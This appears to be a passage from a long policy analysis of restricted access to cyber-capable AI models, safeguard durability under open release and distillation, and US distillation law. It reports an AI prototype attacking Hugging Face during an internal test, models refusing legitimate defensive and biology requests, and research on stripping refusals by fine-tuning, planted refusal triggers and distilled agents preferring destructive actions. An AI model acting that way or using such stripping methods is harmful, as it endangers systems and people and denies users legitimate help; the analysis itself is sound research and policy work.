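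At least at first, far fewer flaws were fixed than found, and giving more people a model that finds flaws helps little if nobody has time to fix them. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching them. A joint report by three security organisations, quoted by CyberScoop, warned that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

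CyberScoop also reports that Claude Security, a product built on the publicly available Opus 4.8, helped users patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That count can't be compared with Glasswing's because it covers repairs rather than discoveries and isn't broken down by severity. But defenders evidently did much useful work without a model restricted to approved users, so those outside the list lost less than the publicity around Mythos implied.

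### The chance of a head start

The main security benefit that supporters claim for a list is time to patch before attackers get the same tool. Commey gives a formula for the chance that it works. Let μ be the yearly rate at which the selected defenders finish deploying protection and τ the length of the defender-first window in years. As before, λS is the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute. The defenders succeed if they finish before the adversary finds a substitute and before the window closes. The probability is

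P = μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defenders win the race with no time limit. The second is the chance that one side or the other finishes within the window. Commey's baseline sets μ at 2.5 and λS at 0.95. For a one-year window, the factors are then 0.725 and 0.968, and their product is about 70%. Commey's pessimistic example sets μ at 0.5 and λS at 4, which gives 11%.

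| Average time to deploy protection | Average time to a substitute | Chance of a head start in a one-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months (baseline) | 70% |
| 4.8 months | 6 months | 55% |
| 4.8 months | 4 months | 45% |
| 2.4 months | 4 months | 62% |
| 2 years | 3 months (pessimistic example) | 11% |

Lengthening the window soon stops helping much. At the baseline, a second year raises the chance only from 70% to 72%, and in the pessimistic example the chance is about 11% even if the window never closes. Faster patching helps much more. It also matters more than one would think from the public argument over membership, because money for repairs can raise μ without admitting anyone new.

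The real value of λS for Mythos was probably worse than Commey's baseline. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Average waits of that length would give a 55% to 69% chance of a head start. In August, four months after Glasswing began, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks, although it still trailed the best closed models. An average wait of four months would lower the chance to 45%, though one release cannot establish an average.

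The formula can also be used to estimate how much the government's early access reduces the chance of a head start. Suppose an adversary starts searching for a substitute on the first day, and the partners get the model only after the government's preview but then have their full year. At the baseline rates, the chance of a head start falls from 70% to 68% with a 14-day preview, 65% with 30 days and 56% with the 90 days in the May draft. The loss is smaller if the government uses the time to protect its own systems. The dispute over the length of the preview was therefore fairly serious, and the industry had a security reason as well as a commercial one for preferring 14 days.

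All of this describes one typical deployment. Commey leaves out patches that do not work, uneven rollout and leaks from the selected defenders.

### Leaks and covert distillation

Every new member gives an attacker another way in, which the formula can include as a further route to a substitute. If each of 200 members had a 0.5% chance per year of letting an adversary in, λS would rise by about 1, and the chance of a head start would drop from 70% to 56%. With 50 members, the chance would be 66%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a programme that wants hundreds of thousands of members needs different protections from one with fifty.

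The calculation overstates the danger in one respect, because it treats a leak as permanent. Glasswing partners use Mythos through Anthropic's service or a cloud provider's and do not hold the weights. An intruder with a partner's account can use the model only until someone notices, whereas an intruder who copied the weights would keep them.

A list should be better at preventing covert distillation, which requires many exchanges with the model. The accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba in June made 28.8 million exchanges in total but averaged only a little over 1,000 each, which might pass for ordinary use. A Red Team member with 75 seats would need 384,000 exchanges per seat to reach the same total. Security teams do run automated agents that generate heavy traffic, so volume alone would not prove copying, but Anthropic would at least know which organisation to question.

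In its September account, Anthropic said that it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos and that Zhipu had given up on Fable. This is some evidence that restricting access makes copying harder. But the account predates October, when Anthropic opened Defense Access to individuals and set no default limit on how many users an organisation can have. A list also protects only the abilities that ordinary users cannot reach. Anyone who wants to copy general coding skill can still pay for Fable, which has the same underlying model as Mythos.

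### Small defenders

In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 had it, or roughly one in a thousand at best. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A large bank can do that, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software generally cannot.

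The newer programmes address part of this objection. The June order directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Individuals can now join the lowest tier of both companies' lists.

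Approved individuals still get less access than approved organisations. Under OpenAI's rules in late November, individuals could apply only for Daybreak Blue, which reduced refusals on models up to GPT-6 Sol. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, kept their standard safeguards for everyone except organisations approved for Daybreak Red. An attacker who uses an open-weight model with its refusals removed doesn't have to wait for access after release.

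The access requirements are another barrier. From 15 December Anthropic's Defense Access bans long-lived access keys and requires login methods that resist phishing. A hospital with two IT staff may find that harder than the application. Such a hospital may do better with a managed service, in which a security firm uses the model on its behalf and hands over finished work. Anthropic accepts applications for these services, which leave the requirements to people with the skill to meet them.

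A list also helps only those who join before they need it. Hugging Face finished analysing its logs within hours, so even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access would have been too slow for someone applying during an attack. Anthropic warns that even approved members may have legitimate requests blocked.

### Allied countries

The June order cut off allied governments and businesses without warning and left them no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the producing state can revoke it within days, even from allies. The easing of the order also favoured Americans, as the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were in the United States. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international Glasswing partners.

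Nationality is a crude test of trust. The order barred Anthropic's own foreign engineers and British hospitals, but it would not have barred an American working for a foreign intelligence service. More than 100 security researchers publicly objected that it was hampering legitimate defensive work (Cyber Security News, 2026).

RUSI argues that the episode will push other countries to build their own models or rely more on open-weight ones. A group of British companies has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Greater reliance on Chinese models would work against a policy intended to keep an advantage over China. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that many countries could train their own frontier models, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for such systems. They recommend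 that countries negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models as a hedge.

Lists need not exclude allies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos Preview. The immediate harm was also probably limited, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, as Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge. But including allies is enough only if their access is guaranteed, and no ally had that guarantee in June. An ally planning its defences for several years cannot rely much on a list that one letter can suspend.

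### Favouritism

A place on a list is worth money. A bank that gets a model weeks before its rivals can secure its systems first, and a developer close to the government may win contracts. Commey points out that developers also have a motive to keep using lists for longer than security requires, since controlled access protects their subscription revenue and hold over customers.

So far the evidence of favouritism is thin. The newsletter thezvi took the restriction on GPT-5.6 as a sign that the White House was not simply punishing Anthropic, with which the Pentagon had quarrelled over military uses of its models. Amazon, whose researchers' report led to the June order, develops its own models but also sells Claude through its cloud service, so it stood both to gain and to lose from the order. But nobody could have detected favouritism if there had been any. An applicant that Anthropic turns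 down can at least compare its evidence with the published requirements and reapply after seven days, whereas a company left off the White House list in September had no published requirements to check its case against.

### Public and internal models

Restrictions on release do not slow training. Andrew Curran, quoted in thezvi, argues that the gap between what the public can use and what the laboratories have internally will therefore widen steadily. The newsletter's own analysis is less pessimistic, because a fixed delay puts everyone behind by a fixed amount of time. If American models are about nine months ahead of Chinese ones and approval takes two months, the American models available to the public are still seven months ahead. That seems right as long as approval times stay constant. But approval may take longer, since each new model gives officials more to check, and when progress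 speeds up, even a two-month delay covers a larger difference in ability.

Lists of approved users offer no protection against models inside a laboratory. OpenAI's prototype attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had access to it. If approval keeps strong models in the laboratory for longer, developers will spend more time using them there, and the voluntary preview in the June order does not require anyone to check how safely they do so.

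## Do safeguards survive open release or distillation?

Approved-user lists, input filters and monitoring run on the developer's own service, so they don't cover copies run from published weights or other models trained on the original's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers about 10% of the time with the company's separate risk-control system and more than 20% of the time without it. Anyone who downloads R1 gets it without that system. The only protections the weights themselves can carry are a trained tendency to refuse and a lack of knowledge of dangerous material.

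### How easily refusals come off

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested altered versions of open-weight models. The newspaper removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes with a publicly available tool and no specialist hardware, according to its report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered models responded to requests involving biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The tool's creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which users had downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called this a known technical challenge for all open models.

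The download figure is a poor measure of misuse, because many people have harmless reasons for wanting a model that refuses less. But it weakens the idea that a lack of skill will stop most opportunistic attackers, since they can download a copy that somebody else has already stripped of its safeguards. Removing safeguards was cheap even before such tools spread. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites earlier work in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing.

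Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, mostly through additional training once the model is otherwise finished. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), an August survey, finds that attackers can consistently undo such protections, including those designed to resist hostile fine-tuning, within dozens of steps of further training on a small set of examples. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried simple attacks that need few resources on models hardened in this way. The attacks' success rate rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

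Removing a model's refusals exposes the knowledge it already has but adds none. A model that never learned the dangerous material should therefore be much harder to misuse, even after someone removes its refusals.

### Training a model without the dangerous material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of them, they first removed biology documents that could help people make weapons. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on harmless questions chosen as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats.

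The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose protections were added after their original training. The attack was still small by a state's standards. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and the 300 million tokens were less than 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the models' original training.

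Filtering also fails if the model is later given the information that was kept out of its training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might, the models used it well. They point out that a person with the same tool could find the passage without the model, so the model's extra help may be limited. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

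How thoroughly developers filter training data matters a great deal. For gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, OpenAI used about half as much material from several biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this had no substantial effect on biology scores compared with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a finer filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. In models of 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much hostile training as undoing "unlearning", in which developers try to train knowledge out of a finished model. Undoing whole-document filtering took only 1.5 times as much as undoing unlearning.

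Filtering pretraining data also works to some extent outside ordinary text. Protein language models learn from the sequences of natural proteins, and developers usually publish their weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), models trained without viral proteins were worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins.

The newest approach is to filter a topic out of the training data and also train the model against it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Its largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The amount of text needed, relative to filtering alone, grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, which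 is encouraging for bigger models. But 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on, and any organised group could collect that much.

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, whereas Glarou and Jaggi undid filtering with about 100,000. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures of success, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a protection's apparent durability seems to depend heavily on the test.

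In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested the models from *Deep Ignorance* and reached the harsher conclusion that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering. They made an easy change to the filtered model that did not affect its behaviour at release. After the same short course of hostile training, the changed model answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, against 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without the change. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

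That may go too far. On questions outside the training set, the altered filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so some of the gap may remain, and the attack lasted 293 steps instead of 10,000. Even so, anyone who relies on filtering now has to show that it holds against an attacker who prepares the model first. In late 2026, filtering is still the best-supported way to protect published weights, but the evidence comes from small models and attacks that cost far less than a state could spend.

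### Testing a model as an attacker would

A developer that cannot rely on refusals can still test what its model would do without them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that evaluating a released model is a poor guide to how later modified copies will behave. OpenAI tried to address this before releasing gpt-oss by making the most dangerous modified copies it could. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars of computing but could not train such a model from scratch.

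They cut the refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly 0% with little loss of general ability. They then trained copies to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one and trailed it on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1.

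Hacking scores barely changed. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and it failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. This also suggests a limit to filtering training data. If hacking depends largely on general skill at programming and using tools, a developer can't filter out that skill without making the model worse at ordinary work.

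OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisory group concluded from the tests that the altered model did not reach the "High" capability level in either field. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with those models. They also had limited training data and fairly simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. Like Bengio and colleagues, they warned against judging each release only by its marginal risk, and thought even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

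The test is more useful as a procedure than as reassurance about today's models, but few companies seem to have adopted it. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. They also object that OpenAI judged its own release by its own framework, with no outside oversight. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have since appeared, as the test's designers had assumed.

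### What a student model inherits

A distilled model may lack safeguards even if nobody deliberately removed them, although American companies often describe such models as having had their safeguards stripped out. If a developer collects only a teacher's answers to coding and mathematics problems, the student sees few refusals to imitate. Further training can also wear away refusals that the student already had, and its developer may never have added safety training of its own.

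The clearest recent experiment on how distillation weakens safeguards is *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took three small models that already had safety training and distilled larger models from the same families into them, using a standard set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. They measured how often each small model complied with harmful requests before and after distillation, and compared the effect with ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions without a teacher model. For each small model, the table gives the test on which distillation did the most damage.

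| Student | Test | Before | After distillation, chat format | After distillation, plain text | After ordinary fine-tuning, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | HarmBench | 12% | 40% | 30% | 23% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16% | 51% | 19% | 53% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | HarmBench | 18% | 31% | 18% | 32% |

The experiment did not aim to make the models less safe, and the teacher models had safety training too. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of Gemma and Qwen as much as distillation did, so much of the loss seems to come from further training of any kind. The format of the training examples also mattered. Training on plain text preserved almost all of Gemma's and Qwen's refusals but improved their usefulness less. Llama was less affected, with its compliance on SORRY-Bench rising only from 27% to 31%.

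Distillation intended to improve safety can reduce it. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that distillation meant to help student models resist disguised harmful requests made them less safe. It also cites a concurrent study in which several kinds of distillation weakened safety. The damage was greater when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word than when it learned from the text alone. A company that distills Claude covertly sees only text, so its students might lose somewhat less safety.

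A distilled student may also get fewer of the teacher's refusals. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers trained teachers on the questions of a difficult science test, then trained students on the teachers' outputs for unrelated tasks. Every student improved on the test, even those that saw only sequences of numbers. The researchers also trained teachers to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared. This behavior passed only weakly to students through text and much more strongly through the teacher's probabilities. A planted trigger is not the same as ordinary safety training, but the result fits the worry that a student copying text picks up skills more readily than refusals.

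Unsafe behavior can also pass from one model to another through text. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that student models learned from clean-looking training data to prefer destructive actions in ambiguous situations, although they mostly still obeyed explicit prohibitions.

A teacher model's refusals may not fully prevent its dangerous abilities from being distilled. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites a finding by Kaunismaa and colleagues that even outputs that have passed through safeguards may help train harmful abilities. Anthropic's safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempt to distill Fable's hacking skills, but this finding suggests that safeguards may not always be enough.

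Developers can produce safe distilled models if they choose to. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes deliberately passing a teacher model's refusals to its students. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but the students did not become similarly overcautious. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 with the original models they were built from. The distilled versions were 2.2 percentage points worse at recognising risky content and 1.3 to 4.9 points worse on two measures of refusal. After additional safety training, they scored well above the originals on all three measures, reaching 83% on recognising risky content, against 76% for the originals.

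The loss there was small and repairable, so when a distilled model has no working safeguards, its developer has usually either chosen to omit them or neglected them. Kimi K3 may be an example. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. They tested K3 before Moonshot published the weights, so no outside user had removed its safeguards. They did not explain in their assessment why the safeguards failed. Even if Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs, it could have trained the model afterwards to refuse harmful requests, as other developers do.

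*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a December ranking of how safely models behave as autonomous agents. That could reflect how much their developers spent on safety rather than any effect of publication or distillation.

None of the experiments described here copied a frontier closed model through its public service, as Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing. The best guess from experiments on small models is that safeguards are often weaker after distillation but rarely absent unless someone removed them or never added them.

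### When removable safeguards are worth having

A state can strip a published model, but refusals may still deter people who would misuse the model only if it were easy. They also get in the way of defenders. Commey, whose wider model compares release policies, gives a condition for when a published model is better with removable safeguards than with almost none:

δm − βfd + (b₁ − b₀) + ρ(I₀ − I₁) > 0

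Here m is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse without safeguards, and δ is the share of m that safeguards deter. d is the capability defenders gain from the model, f is the share of d they lose to refusals and other friction, and β is the harm that a unit of defensive capability prevents. b₁ and b₀ are the yearly general benefits of openness with and without safeguards, I₁ and I₀ are the corresponding one-time losses from being unable to recall the weights, and ρ is the discount rate. There is no term for the state because it can strip the safeguards.

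With Commey's baseline values, safeguards prevent 0.38 units of harm a year. If β is 1, defenders lose 0.20 to friction, and the safeguards also reduce general benefits by 0.06. The reduction in irreversible loss is worth about 0.05 a year. The net benefit of safeguards is therefore about 0.18 a year. The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, before safeguards stopped being worthwhile.

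| Input | Baseline | Safeguards stop being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Share of opportunistic misuse deterred (δ) | 62% | below about 33% |
| Yearly harm from that misuse (m) | 0.62 | below about 0.33 |
| Share of defensive value lost to friction (f) | 13% | above about 25% |
| Harm prevented per unit of defensive capability (β) | 1 | above about 1.9 |

The 62% is an assumption, and the Financial Times tests suggest it may be too high for models that run on ordinary hardware, because stripped copies are easy to find. The figure is more plausible for a model the size of Kimi K3, because the companies that host it can add their own filters or decline to offer a stripped version.

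The friction that safeguards cause for defenders is no better measured. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused legitimate defensive requests at an overall rate close to Commey's 13%, but refused requests to help make a system harder to attack more than three times as often. Users can recover some of the value of a refused request by rephrasing it or switching models. Still, if safeguards hinder defenders that much on the tasks that matter most, they would fail the condition.

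Many open-weight models currently seem to put few obstacles in users' way, at least in biology. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models a routine question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four leading open-weight models answered unmodified. A molecular biologist scored the best answers, from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 85%, against 75% for Opus 5. This was only one question, but it came from the kind of legitimate user whose work a cautious filter hinders.

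Skilled defenders can also remove the safeguards from a published model, so its refusals mostly hinder people who use it unmodified, including volunteer maintainers, hospitals with two IT staff, and casual attackers. Whether removable safeguards do more good than harm depends mainly on how much each group would do with the unrestricted model, which nobody has measured.

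## Should American developers be allowed to distill closed American models into open ones?

Anthropic and other American providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, and Chinese companies have allegedly broken these terms on a very large scale. American developers are more likely to respect them, because a provider can easily sue them or cut them off. Ben Thompson thinks that if foreign rivals will distill closed American models anyway, the United States should let its own developers distill them into open ones.

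### The proposal

In Stratechery in July 2026, Thompson proposed a law with two parts. The first would declare that collecting data to train models is fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The second would bar terms of service that forbid distillation, "for U.S. companies at a minimum". Thompson presents this as a trade in which frontier developers would get legal protection for having learned from text that other people put on the internet, and in return would have to let others learn from their models.

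The main argument for the law is that American know-how already reaches American open models through China. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Chinese developers allegedly train on closed American models without permission and publish the resulting weights, and Western developers then lawfully train on the Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American company, pre-trained its open-weight model Inkling independently but started the fine-tuning with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are also "in large part distilled from Chinese, open-weight models". Lambert's team trained its Olmo models on the outputs of both open and closed models.

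The dependence goes beyond training data. Sequoia cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024.

Sequoia is a venture capital firm, and the start-ups such firms fund would save a great deal if they could distill closed models into their own. Thompson's article doesn't independently confirm this point, because it relies on a long quotation from two investors, Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, whose words also appear in Sequoia's piece. But Lambert, who works for a research institute and opposes hasty action against distillation for other reasons, describes the same practice.

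### What the law already allows

Thompson's law would remove a contractual obstacle, because little else in American law prevents ordinary distillation. The table summarises the analysis by Sokhansanj.

| Legal basis | Distilling through an ordinary account | Distilling through false accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | no claim, because AI output without enough human authorship has no protection | no claim |
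| Patents | poor fit | poor fit |
| Trade secrets | very unlikely | very unlikely, unless the distiller gets hidden material such as full reasoning |
| Contract | often a breach | a breach |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | generally no violation | possible civil or criminal liability |

A trade secret is something its owner makes reasonable efforts to hide, and anyone with an account can read a model's answers. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass collection of online insurance quotes, but that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code.

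Fraud is the more serious risk. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, but not people who misuse information they are entitled to see. An American company that opens an account in its own name and breaks the terms has therefore probably not committed a crime, but one that returns under false names after the provider bans it might have committed one. Sokhansanj compares returning under false names with *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had used other people's credentials to extract protected records from a public state website.

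The first part of Thompson's law would thus do little for distillers, who don't need a copyright exception to use a model's answers. The second part would matter more, but providers could still raise prices, limit traffic or hide their models' reasoning. For example, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a feature Anthropic introduced in October that makes structured reasoning harder to extract by stopping users from editing a conversation's history. This would hinder a lawful American distiller as much as a Chinese one. To guarantee useful access, Congress would also have to tell providers what they must sell, which Thompson does not propose.

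The current ban is also looser in practice than its wording suggests. Lambert calls distillation from closed models a grey area and says that, before the recent Chinese cases, only one prominent case involved a provider restricting a company's accounts over it. Most start-ups and research groups with modest resources have very likely done some distillation. Thompson's law would make the biggest difference to large companies, whose lawyers worry about terms that nobody has yet enforced against them.

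### The policy in Washington

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The memorandum commits the administration to sharing information with American companies, developing defences with them and exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Kratsios also wrote that the campaigns let those actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to ASIS International, a security professionals' association. But he called distillation a "vital part" of creating open models when developers use it legitimately, so the memorandum does not settle whether a provider should be able to forbid American companies to distill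 its models.

The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Semafor also reported that the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions in July.

The main bill in the House of Representatives is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. As introduced, it would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract the abilities of closed American models without authorisation, and require a public list of them. Officials would then decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it, and the President could freeze their property in the United States.

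The bill counts extraction as an attack if it gets around access controls, uses fraudulent credentials or simply breaks terms that forbid training on a model's outputs. Lambert would object to the last criterion. In Lambert's view, the Chinese companies did wrong by jailbreaking models and disguising who they were to get access, and calling this a "distillation attack" taints a technique that most of the industry uses. By the bill's definition, a French start-up that opened an account honestly and trained a small model on the answers would be an attacker if the terms forbade it. An American start-up that did the same could not appear on the list, since the bill covers only foreign companies and individuals. The bill and Thompson's law could therefore coexist, with Congress freeing American companies from the terms and punishing foreigners for breaking them.

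Even supporters of the AI model theft bill want changes. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, says it needs targeted amendments to avoid discouraging legitimate research. Just Security, which favours sanctions, points out that freezing a Chinese developer's property would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on its open-weight models. Penalties for covert distillation could therefore fall partly on Western developers who lawfully learn from the resulting models.

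Two narrower bills deal with defence against distillation. One, described in Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, would let AI companies share more information about distillation and other threats. Companies have been cautious about sharing it because they fear breaking antitrust law. The other, from October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define a distillation attack and develop voluntary standards for preventing one, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

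By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these bills, and no law gave American companies a right to distill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, names three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. The Huizenga bill is not among them, though Just Security thought in April that leaders might add it. The defence bill had not yet passed, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Zhou notes that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese model developer on the Entity List over distillation. The restrictions in force are the providers' own terms and defences, and the chip controls.

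### Would it close the gap with Chinese open models?

When Amazon's Ergo appeared in December, it trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 82 days on Raschka's index, and Kimi was 93 days behind the closed frontier. American developers are already allowed to train on Kimi's outputs, so closed developers' terms of service can't explain the 82-day gap. Part of that gap is the time it takes to train on any teacher's outputs, and part probably reflects spending and priorities. Direct access to closed teachers might remove much of the 93-day gap between Kimi and the closed frontier, which would be a real gain.

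Thompson and Lambert disagree about how much a better teacher helps. Thompson thinks the advantage has grown because reinforcement learning now matters so much, and Chinese companies can use American models as teachers instead of building every training environment from scratch. Lambert thinks another model's answers help least in reinforcement learning, because the student must make its own attempts. They may both be partly right, since a teacher can set problems and grade the student's own attempts, as DeepSeek allegedly had Claude do.

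An open-weight teacher also has advantages over a closed one. A developer running Kimi on its own hardware can read all of its reasoning and record the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and nobody can close the developer's account. A closed model is more capable, but its provider may show only a summary of its reasoning or none at all. Going through Chinese models therefore delays American developers somewhat but gives them richer training data, which Thompson's law would not require closed providers to supply.

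### Would foreign developers benefit too?

If an American developer distilled Claude into an open model, Moonshot could download it the same day. It would no longer need false accounts to get those capabilities, and it could study the new model's full reasoning. China would gain little from a model worse than its own best, but if the law achieved its aim of producing a better one, Chinese developers would have a better teacher than before.

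Thompson's case relied on distillation being nearly impossible to stop, but the November delays at Zhipu and Moonshot suggest that American defences have some effect. The Business Times describes the ability to develop competitive models at much lower cost as a key Chinese advantage that the defences and the chip controls now put at risk. A strong American open model distilled from a closed one would give Chinese developers some of that advantage back.

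The law would also make covert distillation harder to detect. Providers look for heavy, coordinated traffic that concentrates on particular abilities, and the Huizenga bill would let officials infer an attacker's purpose from such signs. If American companies could lawfully send the same traffic, it would no longer be suspicious in itself. Providers would have to rely on knowing who their customers were, but Chinese developers have allegedly been using false identities and shell companies for months.

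The investor Kevin Xu, quoted by Lambert, argues that if Chinese companies are "addicted to distillation", they may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, whereas cutting them off might force them to. On this view, American open models would do little harm because they would keep Chinese developers behind. That is possible, but Chinese researchers already publish original methods, and a developer two or three months behind can still do most of the things that worry American officials.

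### Who would pay for frontier models?

In CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), one sponsor of the October bill said that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation attacks reward stealing over innovation. Lawful distillation by a domestic rival could weaken the incentive to innovate even more, because the rival could sell to American businesses and government agencies that would never buy from Moonshot.

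Thompson thinks the frontier companies would be fine, and uses a commodity market to explain why. Three suppliers can each make 10 units, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. Buyers want 25 units at $20, so the price settles near $20. The cheapest supplier makes a profit of $100, the second makes $50, and the third makes nothing. Thompson believes Anthropic and OpenAI are the cheapest suppliers of a given level of intelligence, since they have served it for longer and use their best models to cut their own costs. They also have products, such as coding tools, that customers tend to stick with.

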